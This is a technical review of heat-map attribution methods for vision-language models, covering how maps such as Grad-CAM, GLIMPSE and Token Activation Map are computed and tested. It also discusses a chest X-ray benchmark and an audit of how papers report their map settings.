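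One study compared ChartGemma, a small model trained to read charts, with two sizes of Janus-Pro and LLaVA-1.5 on a 12-question test of chart reading, and judged the maps by eye. Only ChartGemma answered the question about Japan correctly, and only its maps singled out Japan's bar. The other models' maps mainly marked printed words such as "Japan" and "speed". In other cases the map and the answer disagreed. When asked which city's metro has the most stations, ChartGemma answered "Beijing", although its map was hottest on Shanghai, the correct answer.

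Dong and Crisan infer from the weak focus on the bars that LLaVA may have answered from prior knowledge and ignored the chart. The maps are poor evidence for this because rescaling hides how much the image contributed. Asking the same question with a blank image would test the inference directly. The maps also changed from layer to layer. For a pie chart, ChartGemma's layer 9 map emphasised the diameter, while its layer 13 map localised the right wedge. Showing only the layer 13 map would make the model's behaviour look neater than the full set does.

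### GLIMPSE

Shen (2025) designed *GLIMPSE* to produce one heat map for a whole response. It starts from Chefer and colleagues' general method and adds weights for heads, layers and words.

For each generated word, let $G^{l,h}$ be the product of attention and gradient in one head, with negative entries set to zero. Where the general method averages the heads equally, GLIMPSE computes

$$\rho_h = \frac{\sum_{i,j}G^{l,h}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(\partial z_t/\partial A^{l,h}_{ij})}, \qquad w_h = \mathrm{softmax}_h(\rho_h/\lambda)$$

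The ratio $\rho_h$ is high when a head concentrates its attention where the gradient is positive. It cannot exceed 1, and with Shen's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, the heads' weights tend to be similar. For example, a head with a ratio of 0.10 gets only 17% more weight than a head with a ratio of 0.02.

The layer weights matter far more. Each layer's weight $\alpha_l$ is proportional to the total size of its gradients times $e^{0.2\,l}$, so later layers count for more. GLIMPSE combines a layer's heads into a table $E_l$, scales its rows to add up to one, and updates the relevance table $R$:

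$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_l E_l)R$$

As printed, this adds $R$ twice, which after rescaling has the same effect as halving every $\alpha_l$.

Shen used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has 64 layers. Before gradients are taken into account, the exponential factor gives the last ten layers 86% of the weight and the last twenty 98%. GLIMPSE therefore depends mostly on the last layers, though it nominally uses all of them. In the ablation tests, Shen measured the rank correlation between the heat maps and records of where people looked when answering the same questions.

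| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full GLIMPSE | 0.250 |
| Equal head weights | 0.234 |
| Last 20 layers only | 0.237 |
| No preference for later layers | −0.167 |
| No weight for the word's probability | 0.185 |

Grad-CAM reached 0.020 in the same test. Shen describes it as using gradients with respect to the final layer. This cannot mean the final layer's output, because a map computed there would be blank. Shen also reports the settings that scored best, apparently on the same pictures, so part of GLIMPSE's lead may come from tuning.

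GLIMPSE combines the maps of all the words, weighting each map by its word's probability $p_t$ times the word's average relevance to the prompt. This is nearly the opposite of differentiating the response's log-probability, where a word's weight shrinks as its probability rises. GLIMPSE's weighting helps with some errors. When Qwen2.5-VL listed noodles among dishes that contained none, the word had a low probability and added little to the final map. But a wrong word with a high probability would keep its weight, and so would "Tower" after "Eiffel", because a word can be probable without coming from the image.

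### Token Activation Map

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start from a simpler map that needs no backward pass. Let $F_i$ be image token $i$ after the last layer and $w_t$ the vector with which the model's output layer computes the logit of word $t$. The raw map is

$$A_i^t = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_i\cdot w_t)$$

This is the logit that the word would get if the model predicted the next token from that patch.

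Li and colleagues treat this map as equivalent to Grad-CAM because the gradient of $F_i\cdot w_t$ is $w_t$. That is correct for the image token's own logit, but the logit of the word in the answer comes from the latest token, and its gradient at the final image tokens is zero. Their map therefore corresponds to Grad-CAM for a target score that the model doesn't use when it generates the answer. Comparing CLIP's final patch tokens with a text is a similar case.

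The raw maps of related words overlap. In one example, the map for "fork" also covers a plate that the caption mentioned earlier. To remove this, Token Activation Map builds an interference map from all the earlier words $k$, including those of the prompt, and subtracts it:

$$B_i = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_{k'} r_{k'}}A_i^k, \qquad \bar A_i = A_i^t - s\,B_i$$

The relevance $r_k$ is the positive part of the logit for word $t$ at the position of word $k$. It is set to zero if the two words are identical, so that an earlier occurrence of a word doesn't cancel a later one. The scale $s = \sum_i A_i^t B_i/\sum_i B_i^2$ minimizes the sum of squares of the remainder.

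Suppose the raw map for "fork" is 3 on the fork, 4 on the plate and 1 on the table, and the interference map is 0, 2 and 1 on the same patches. Then $s = 9/5 = 1.8$, and the remainders are 3, 0.4 and −0.8. The fork replaces the plate as the brightest patch. A filter then removes isolated bright cells by sorting the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and taking a weighted average that favours those near the median.

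Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, attribute the overlap to word order. If a caption names a horse and then its rider, the hidden state that produces "rider" still carries information about the horse. But the raw map is computed only from the image tokens and the fixed vector $w_t$, not from that hidden state. In a causal model, the image tokens precede the caption and can't be affected by it, so the raw map for "rider" is the same whether "horse" came earlier, later or not at all. The overlap more likely arises because related words have similar output vectors, as with the prompt "sheep" and a picture of a dog.

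The subtraction makes the maps depend on word order. In "a plate and a fork", the fork's map loses what it shares with the plate's, while in "a fork and a plate", the plate's map loses the shared part. The subtraction can also remove real evidence for a later word. If a caption contains "dog" and then "puppy", both words refer to the same patches, and if the interference map is proportional to the map for "puppy", the subtraction removes that map entirely.

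On COCO captions written by the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the two steps had these effects:

| Version | Overlap with the named object (%) | Map left dark for words like "the" (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Both | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

Subtraction mostly darkens the maps of words that don't name anything, while the filter improves the outlines of objects. Across seven models from the Qwen2-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 families, the combined score rose by 5.5 to 11.0 points. All these figures measure localisation, and the second column is based on the assumption that a map for "the" should be dark.

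Fanelli and colleagues applied the method to descriptions of 1,000 paintings. The brightest tenth of the cells held 30% of the heat for concrete objects and 26% for words about style, such as "loose brushwork". Heat was therefore slightly more concentrated for objects, as one would expect. For a name like "van Gogh", the map can show which patches match the name, but not whether the model recognised the brushwork or predicted the name from the words already written.

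### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight even though its content isn't relevant. One cause is the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful. When the sink is an image token, a raw attention map shows a bright spot on an empty part of the picture, and the spot may stay there as the model generates successive words.

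Multiplying by the gradient can remove the spot, because the gradient of an attention weight is small if the token's value vector contributes little to the score. This depends on the type of weighting. In the example, one head attends to a sink on the wall and to the dog:

| Patch | Attention | Gradient | Entrywise weighting | Pooled weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (sink) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.153 |
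| Dog | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

Entrywise weighting makes the dog about eight times as bright as the wall. Pooled weighting multiplies both patches by the average gradient, 0.255, and leaves the sink six times as bright as the dog.

Entrywise weighting also fails to remove a sink's spot from the heat map if the sink's value vector affects the score, for example by raising the logits of many words at once. Taking the gradient of the difference between two words' logits would cancel the part of this effect that the words share. CLIP's image encoder also produces patch tokens with unusually large norms, which are different from sinks. They sit on background patches but store information about the whole image. If LLaVA's language model uses that information, the gradient at these tokens is large and the heat map still highlights the background.

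The closest evidence comes from the DEX-AR study, which compared raw attention with attention times gradient, both summed over all layers. Multiplying by the gradient raised the share of heat on the objects from 16.0% to 26.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20.5% to 23.2% for Florence-2. Some heat therefore moved off the background, but the comparison doesn't separate sinks from other background patches. Sinks also don't account for every stray spot, since Li and colleagues needed a filter for isolated bright cells in a map that uses no attention weights. A direct test would be to identify the image tokens that draw high attention for every question and word, then measure their share of the heat with and without the gradient.

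## What tests show about the maps

A heat map can look right to a reader without reflecting how the model computed its score. Researchers therefore hide parts of the image and measure the effect, compare maps with objects that people have marked, or check whether a map changes when the model's weights do. These tests measure different things, so a map can do well on one and badly on another.

### Deletion and insertion

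The deletion test used for Grad-ECLIP hides parts of the image in order, starting with those brightest in the heat map. The insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the parts in the same order. Both tests record the model's output after each step. Suppose the photograph of the dog has four patches. The head contributes 0.5 to the score, the body 0.2, the bed 0.1 and the wall nothing, and a blank image scores 0.

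| Order of the patches | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, bed, wall | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Wall, bed, body, head | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.56 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.24 |

A good map has a low average in the deletion test and a high one in the insertion test. A random order has the same expected average in both, here 0.4, because both tests then give the model every number of patches, chosen at random. If a method's two averages are nearly equal, its ranking of the patches is probably no better than chance.

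Deletion measures whether a region is necessary for the score, and insertion measures whether it is sufficient, so the two tests can disagree. If the picture contains two dogs, hiding one may barely lower the score for "a dog", although adding either dog alone to a blank image would raise the score a great deal.

### Overlap with marked objects

Suppose a picture has 100 cells, a dog covers 20 of them, and a map marks 40 cells, 15 of which lie on the dog. The map's recall, the share of the dog's cells that it marks, is 75%. Its precision, the share of its marked cells that lie on the dog, is 37.5%. Its overlap is the 15 shared cells divided by the 45 cells that are on the dog, marked, or both, which is 33%. A map that marked the whole picture would have a recall of 100% but a precision and overlap of only 20%. A heat map has no sharp edge, so these measures require a threshold for which cells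 count as marked, and the choice of threshold can change all three figures.

High overlap with an object suggests that a map is faithful only if the model used the object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, show a picture in which CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but seems to rely on the water around it. A faithful map would highlight the water, so it would score worse on overlap with the bird than a map that outlined the bird and hid this reliance. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average and by more than 50 for some classes, although flaws in the edited pictures may account for part of the drop.

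Overlap also depends on which model the map explains. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for keeping its heat maps inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant part of each picture. The brightest point of the map fell inside the box 24.5% of the time before training and 38.6% afterwards. The mapping method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model.

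### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed another check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a trained model's weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time starting from the output, and compute the map again. A fully randomised model retains nothing it learned about dogs, so if its map for "a dog" still outlines the dog, with a rank correlation of, say, 0.95 with the original, the map probably follows edges and contrast in the picture. A correlation near zero indicates that the map depends on what the model learned.

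A researcher can randomise CLIP's image and text encoders separately. Randomising only the text encoder would leave a raw self-attention map of the image unchanged. A Grad-CAM map that treats attention heads as channels would change only through its one weight per head, so it could still resemble the original. A map that changes under randomisation is not necessarily faithful, since it can depend on the model's weights and still highlight patches that have no effect on the score.

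### Testing the score that the map explains

A deletion test has to measure the same score that the map explains. In a variant of the earlier muzzle-and-fur example, the muzzle adds 0.4 to the similarity to "dog" and 0.1 to the similarity to "cat", while the fur adds 0.5 and 0.6. The fur then ranks first in a map for "dog", but the muzzle ranks first in a map for "dog rather than cat".

| Patch hidden first | "Dog" (0.9 at the start) | "Dog" minus "cat" (0.2 at the start) |
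|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fur | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Each map is correct for its own score, so the result of a test depends on which score it measures. Hiding the fur lowers the similarity to "dog" more than hiding the area the contrastive map highlights, so the contrastive map does worse when the test measures that similarity. The contrastive map does better when the test measures the difference, which rises when the fur is hidden.

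Published tests of CLIP often use maps for the similarity to one class name but measure accuracy, which changes only when another class name overtakes the correct one. A region that raises the similarity to every class name equally has a large effect on the mapped score but none on accuracy. Tests of generative models have the same mismatch if the map explains one word and the test measures the probability of a whole response.

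### Chest X-rays with a verified region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark that measures overlap only where there is evidence that the model used the marked region. MedGround-Bench starts from three sets of X-rays on which experts had boxed the findings. Each finding becomes a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" For each of six models, a question stays in the benchmark only if it passes three checks:

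1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, removes the finding from the boxed region.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits everything outside the box.

The checks left 1,880 cases in which a model answers directly and 2,060 in which it reasons step by step first. Between 1.4% and 20% of the questions passed, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of answer. In direct mode, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from one dataset, ImaGenome, correctly, but only 3% passed all three checks. This doesn't prove that the model used the wrong region in the rest. All the questions seem to be about findings that are present, so a model that tends to answer yes would be right and would keep answering yes after the edit. The editor may also have left traces of the finding.

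Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. A program drew boxes around the brightest parts of each heat map and compared them with the experts' boxes. The table gives percentages for direct answers, averaged over the models.

| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
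| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Attention, best head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention probably produced boxes that covered most of the X-ray. Its recall is almost 100% and its overlap equals its precision, which happens when the predicted boxes contain the whole marked region. Its second-highest overlap on two of the datasets is therefore a misleading sign of how well it located that region. Grad-CAM still did slightly worse, with an average overlap of 23.7 compared with 26.3, weighted by the number of cases.

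Some of the poor results come from using a fixed threshold to turn maps into boxes. With thresholds tuned on 144 separate questions, three other methods (attention, occlusion and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one) averaged 25.3 to 26.4. Attention improved greatly from 14.0, but still did no better than very broad boxes. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

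Xiong and colleagues describe the attribution tensor for Grad-CAM only as "hidden states". They chose the layer for each model by its overlap on the same 144 questions. The target score for step-by-step answers is the probability of the whole generated text, but they don't state the score for direct answers. If it was the logit of "yes" alone, the map may include evidence that also raised "no". The result is evidence against one hidden-state version of Grad-CAM, tuned for localisation, and can't be extended to versions that use attention maps with a different score.

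MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and selects the region whose removal most lowers the log-probability of the answer. Its 11 regions come from ImaGenome, the dataset on which its lead is largest. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked areas appear to be much smaller, plain occlusion came within about one point of MedFocus.

Precision in this benchmark can also penalise a faithful map. An edit outside the box might lower the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the answer, and the case would still pass the third check. A map that correctly highlighted this evidence outside the box would lose precision.

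### Everyday photographs with Qwen2.5-VL

Gong and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They measured the average log-likelihood of the model's own response and rescaled it so that a blank image scores 0 and the original image 100. These are the results with 30% of the pixels deleted or inserted:

| Map | Deletion: COCO | Deletion: GranDf | Deletion: OpenPSG | Insertion: COCO | Insertion: GranDf | Insertion: OpenPSG |
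|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 74.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 16.1 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 38.4 | 26.0 | 24.4 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 44.6 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 30.4 | 39.7 |
| Token Activation Map | 73.3 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 30.9 |
| Gong and colleagues' map | 50.3 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 35.9 |

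AttnLRP passes the score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Gong and colleagues' own map adds up what each image token contributes directly to a word's logit through attention, without a backward pass. They designed it to be fast enough to use during training, and concede that gradient or masking methods may be more faithful.

Grad-CAM has the worst deletion score on all three datasets, and its insertion score beats only raw attention's. Attention rollout, which uses no gradient, beats both methods.

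The Grad-CAM row is hard to interpret because Gong and colleagues don't report which target score or layer they used. Its results are also identical in all 18 columns to those of CAM, an older method they list as a separate baseline. This would happen if the program differentiated the final image tokens' own logits for the words of the response. The Grad-CAM map would then explain a score that the model doesn't use to write its response, as the raw map behind Token Activation Map does. A copying error could also explain the match. Either way, the study doesn't show how Grad-CAM performs on a middle layer when the target score is the logit of a generated word.

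### Maps built by intervention

Hiding parts of the image can produce a heat map as well as test one. Agarwal and colleagues do this inside CLIP. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, groups patch tokens with similar vectors into clusters, seven in their illustrations. For each cluster, it sets the attention scores of those patches to minus infinity before the softmax, in every layer and head, so no token can draw on them. Each patch in the cluster then gets the same value, which is the resulting drop in cosine similarity divided by the total of the drops for all clusters. If hiding the dog lowers the cosine from 0.30 to 0.22 and hiding the bed lowers it to 0.28, the dog gets 0.8 and the bed 0.2. If hiding most clusters raises the similarity, the total can be negative, which reverses every sign in the map.

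On ImageNet, CLIP's average accuracy with these maps was 0.181 during deletion and 0.418 during insertion, better on both tests than with Grad-ECLIP or Grad-CAM. Agarwal and colleagues don't state which layer they used for Grad-CAM in these results. Their figures for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to three decimals, so they probably come from the Grad-ECLIP paper. In that case, the Grad-CAM map explains the cosine similarity and uses patch tokens from the second-to-last block. The comparison is then fair only if both studies filled in deleted pixels the same way. The test also measures accuracy, although all these maps explain similarity.

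Search-based attribution goes further and builds the whole ranking of image regions from measured scores. A greedy search first shows the model each region alone and keeps the one with the highest score. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest score, until all are ranked. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report about 4,000 forward passes per image for this search, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Their own method, TRACE, finds a good starting set of regions by sampling many sets of a fixed size, then sampling more sets like the best ones.

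Gu and colleagues tested these methods on POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. They used the probability of the answer token as the target.

| Method | Insertion, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Deletion, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Insertion, LLaVA-1.5 | Deletion, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 | 0.915 | 0.484 |
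| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.935 | 0.367 | 0.917 | 0.469 |

LLaVA-CAM, a CAM-type method for generative models, has almost equal insertion and deletion scores, so its ranking was apparently no better than random. The table does not include plain Grad-CAM, so this result does not directly apply to it.

The search has an advantage on the insertion test because it selects regions with the same kind of measurement. Regions that produce the answer on an otherwise blank image may also differ from the evidence the model used when it had the whole image. They can still be useful. On 270 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly, a single mask from TRACE corrected 255 answers. LLaVA-CAM corrected 188, although it could try masks of every size from its ranking.

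*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that requires much less computation and needs only the model's output probabilities. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the target object is present, which takes 16 queries. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. For example, a row at 0.9 and a column at 0.8 give 0.72 in the cell where they cross. If two matching objects sit in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners.

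The AnswerMap study used Qwen3-VL-4B for its main tests. The first test checks whether the map is bright at the point the model gives when asked to locate an object, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance. The second test uses questions the model had answered correctly. It greys out the parts of the image under the eight brightest of the map's 64 cells and counts how many answers change.

| Map | Agreement with the model's own point | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
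|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion, 65 queries | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues' general method | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

This comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM. The closest method it includes is the general method, which multiplies attention by its gradient. The general method does clearly better than raw attention, but *AnswerMap* does not specify which score the gradient came from. In the deletion test on three other models, AnswerMap changed the answer less than one percentage point more often than occlusion did, so its main advantage there is that it needs less computation.

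An AnswerMap heat map explains a different score from the one behind the original answer. AnswerMap builds the map from yes-or-no answers about isolated strips, while the model gave its original answer after receiving the whole image. The deletion test shows that the two often depend on the same region, but the method does not guarantee this.

### The problem of unnatural images

Covering the middle of a photograph with a grey block may lower the score because the result is unlike most training images, even if the hidden part contained no useful evidence. Gong and colleagues' results suggest this happens. When they revealed only each map's brightest 5% of pixels on a blank canvas, every map they tested on OpenPSG scored below zero, from −2.7 to −11.8, meaning that the response was less likely than with no picture at all.

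One reply is to hide a random region of the same size as a control. In the AnswerMap study, greying out random cells changed 8.2% of the answers on TextVQA, while greying out the map's own cells changed 53.4%, so grey squares alone can't explain the effect. Blurring the map's cells instead changed 54.0%. Ideally, the control should also match the region's shape, since a model may react differently to eight scattered holes than to one large one. Xiong and colleagues did this for MedFocus by masking a box of the same size elsewhere in the X-ray, and the probability of the answer fell far less.

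A more realistic edit avoids the grey block but can introduce other changes, so MedGround-Bench also requires the answer to stay the same after edits outside the marked region. MedFocus's overlap with the marked regions was lower with realistic edits by RadEdit (32.3) than with black boxes (37.9), even though RadEdit had helped to select the test cases.

Agarwal and colleagues build their maps by blocking attention instead of changing pixels, because the result of masking depends on what replaces the missing part. Their deletion test still replaces pixels with random noise. CLIP's training never removed patches from its attention, so blocking attention may produce activations as unusual as a grey square is in an image. Another remedy is to retrain the model on masked images until they are no longer unusual, but the test would then measure a different model from the one the map explains.

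### Moving the map while the prediction stays the same

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) found that very small changes to an image can move CLIP's heat map to an unrelated part of the picture without changing the predicted class. They argue that such maps are a poor basis for trust, since a system that monitors only predictions would not detect the change.

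Babadi and Karimipour measured maps of the cosine similarity between patch tokens and a text, not Grad-CAM maps. This makes the finding less surprising, because CLIP's score doesn't use its final patch tokens. A change to the image can alter those tokens while barely changing the [CLS] token and therefore the prediction. Babadi and Karimipour also show examples in which ScoreCAM, RISE (a random-masking method) and a gradient-based method produce different maps after the change, but they report no measurements for these.

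A Grad-CAM map drawn from tensors that do feed into the score could also change, since two images can have the same score but different gradients. The new map could still be right, because the model may reach the same prediction from different patches in the altered image. A deletion test on both images could settle this. If hiding the newly bright patches lowers the score of the altered image but not of the original, the map reflects a real change in which patches the model relies on.

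## How published papers specify their maps, and what a full specification contains

Several of the poor test results for Grad-CAM are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't report which score they differentiated or which layer they used. In an August 2026 audit, Wall and colleagues examined how often papers that apply Grad-CAM to Vision Transformers leave out such details.

### The audit

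On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept papers from the Computer Vision Foundation's open-access site (which hosts conferences such as CVPR), the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal IEEE Access. This left about 550 candidates, which they screened by hand. They read the 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM, or a relative such as ScoreCAM, to a model with image tokens, 54 of which concerned vision-language models. They sorted all 175 by what each paper cites as the basis for its maps.

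| Basis for the maps | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| An adaptation to transformers that the paper justifies or explicitly follows | 26 | 15% |
| Work on such an adaptation, without saying that the paper uses it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the code library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Citing the original Grad-CAM paper doesn't identify the attribution tensor for a pure transformer, which has no last convolutional layer to use as the default. Citing the library doesn't identify it either, because users choose the layer themselves.

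Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 describe distinct adaptations and the other 13 use one of these. Eight use ALBEF's, three use the version by Chefer and colleagues that treats attention heads as channels, one uses CLIP-ES's and one uses Plug-and-Play VQA's.

The citation counts cover all 175 papers, and Wall and colleagues give no separate figures for vision-language models. Their paper-by-paper table suggests that reporting is better in vision-language papers, since about 20 of those 54 define an adaptation or explicitly follow one, compared with 7 of the other 121. (The total is 27 instead of 26 because the table lists two followers of Plug-and-Play VQA.) Even so, well over half of the vision-language papers do neither.

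The sample leaves out most specialist medical journals and many conferences, and covers only the first months of 2026. The search terms could miss papers that name CLIP or LLaVA but never mention a Vision Transformer. The audit measures how well authors describe their maps, not whether the maps are faithful.

### What the descriptions leave out

"Attention map" can mean a self-attention map or a cross-attention map. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding*, use heat maps to test how well four models locate the object that a phrase describes. Their main text mentions only "an intermediate attention map", so the audit lists its type as unspecified. However, they give the missing details in their supplement:

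| Model | Target score | Attention map | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity | Self-attention in the image encoder | Last |
| ALBEF | Matching score | Cross-attention from words to image | Third in the multimodal encoder |
| METER | Matching score | Self-attention in the upper image encoder | Fourth |
| BLIP-2 | Matching score | Cross-attention from learned queries to image | Sixth |

METER is a fusion encoder whose separate stacks of image and text layers exchange information through cross-attention. BLIP-2 collects information from the image with 32 learned vectors, called queries, so the rows of its map don't stand for words. A reader of the main text who assumed that all four models use word-to-image attention would be wrong about three of them.

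The study of coloured shapes by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also doesn't state which layer it uses. Wall and colleagues think the activations most likely come from before the attention step, because later ones typically can't be reshaped into a grid. This reason is weak, because Wall and colleagues reshape later tensors themselves in their terrier demonstration. The location matters because, as shown earlier, patches in CLIP's last block have no gradient after the attention step, so a map read there would be blank. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the result CLIP's "visual attention", since the map they describe is made from activations, not attention weights.

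Even careful descriptions often don't say at which step the averaging happens. Zeng and colleagues multiply each head's attention by its gradient and average the heads. Their formula also contains a ReLU, but they don't say whether the program applies it before or after averaging. In the earlier two-head example, applying the ReLU first made one patch twice as bright as the other, while averaging first made them equal.

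The same question arises when a name consists of several tokens. *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) presents PnP-OVSS, a system that outlines the objects in a picture without training for the task. The audit describes the source of PnP-OVSS's attention maps as ambiguous, but an earlier version of the paper, *Plug-and-Play, Dense-Label-Free Extraction* (Luo, Sigal and colleagues, 2023), specifies text-to-image cross-attention and, for BLIP, head 10 of layer 8.

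It is less clear how they handle class names with several tokens. They average the tokens' attention maps, and their formula differentiates with respect to that average. BLIP doesn't use the average to compute its score, so the score has no gradient with respect to it. A program must instead take the gradient at each token's own row and combine the results somehow. Suppose the two tokens of "potted plant" give a patch attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of 1 and −1. Clamping negative gradients to zero, multiplying each gradient by its attention weight and then averaging gives 0.3. Multiplying the average attention by the average gradient gives 0.

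The sign of the gradient is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues write that they want the attention that contributes most to the verdict "match", but their formula keeps the positive gradients of the matching loss, which mark attention that would raise the loss and so weaken the match. A reader who followed the formula literally would highlight the patches that the intended map leaves dark. Their program probably reverses the sign, because adding the gradient improved their outlines.

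A citation can also mislead readers about which method a paper used. Luo and colleagues cite ALBEF and Plug-and-Play VQA as earlier work that sharpens attention maps with gradients. A reader could reasonably assume that their own method, PnP-OVSS, averages over all heads, as both of those do, but it uses only one head. Wall and colleagues therefore count a method as reused only if the authors clearly say they used it.

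Because the audit missed these details, it may also understate how well some of the other papers specify their maps. Still, details in a supplement help only readers who know to look there.

### When a later step uses the map

In the audit, 135 papers use Grad-CAM only for pictures, 17 use it for quantitative analysis and 23 make it part of a working system. According to the paper-by-paper table, 16 of these 23 systems involve vision-language models. A gap in a map's description affects how readers interpret a figure when the map is only an illustration, but it can change the system's output when a later step uses the map.

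PnP-OVSS turns its maps into outlines as follows:

1. BLIP receives the picture and one prompt that lists every class in the dataset, in the form "A picture of [class 1] [class 2]" and so on.
2. The program computes a gradient-weighted cross-attention map for each class.
3. It adds up the maps of all classes, removes the brightest half of the remaining patches and repeats the calculation, for four rounds of removal in total.
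4. It adds up each class's maps over the rounds and applies a threshold.
5. It blurs the resulting masks and adjusts their edges to follow colours in the picture.

The choice of layer and head has a very large effect on the result. Luo and colleagues measured the mean overlap with hand-drawn regions on COCO Stuff, a dataset with 171 classes:

| Cross-attention used | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 12, average of all heads | 5.8 |
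| Layer 9, average of all heads | 25.8 |
| Layer 8, average of all heads | 25.3 |
| Layer 8, worst single head | 3.8 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 29.6 |

Someone who rebuilt the system from the words "cross-attention with Grad-CAM" could therefore get anything from a useful segmenter to one that hardly works. Averaging the heads of layer 8, as Plug-and-Play VQA does, would lose about four points.

Luo and colleagues chose the layer and head by a random search that needs no object outlines. For each candidate setting, the program keeps only the masked region of a picture and checks whether CLIP scores it as a better match for the class name than a black image. This makes the choice reproducible, but it selects maps that cover recognisable objects, which are not necessarily the maps that best reflect BLIP's matching score.

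The model matters just as much. With 768-pixel images, the overlap on PASCAL VOC was 54.1% for a BLIP checkpoint fine-tuned on Flickr and 55.7% for one fine-tuned on COCO. In the supplement to the published version, Luo and colleagues report only 11.1% for ALBEF. They suspect this is because ALBEF is smaller and was trained on less data.

Later processing also improved the final outlines more than gradient weighting did. On PASCAL Context, the overlap was 19.8% with attention alone and 21.6% after gradient weighting. The rounds of patch removal raised it to 27.2%, and the blurring and edge adjustment raised it to 42.8%. A paper that reported only the last figure would give a poor idea of the heat map's own accuracy.

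Zeng and colleagues use their maps both to test models and to train them. Each sample in their test, ARPGrounding, pairs a picture of two objects, such as a brown dog and a black dog, with a phrase for each. A model passes a sample only if each phrase's map is brighter, on average, on its own object than on the other. Random maps would pass 25% of the time. CLIP passed 42.8% of the samples in which the phrases differed in an attribute such as colour, but 9.2% of those in which they differed in a relation.

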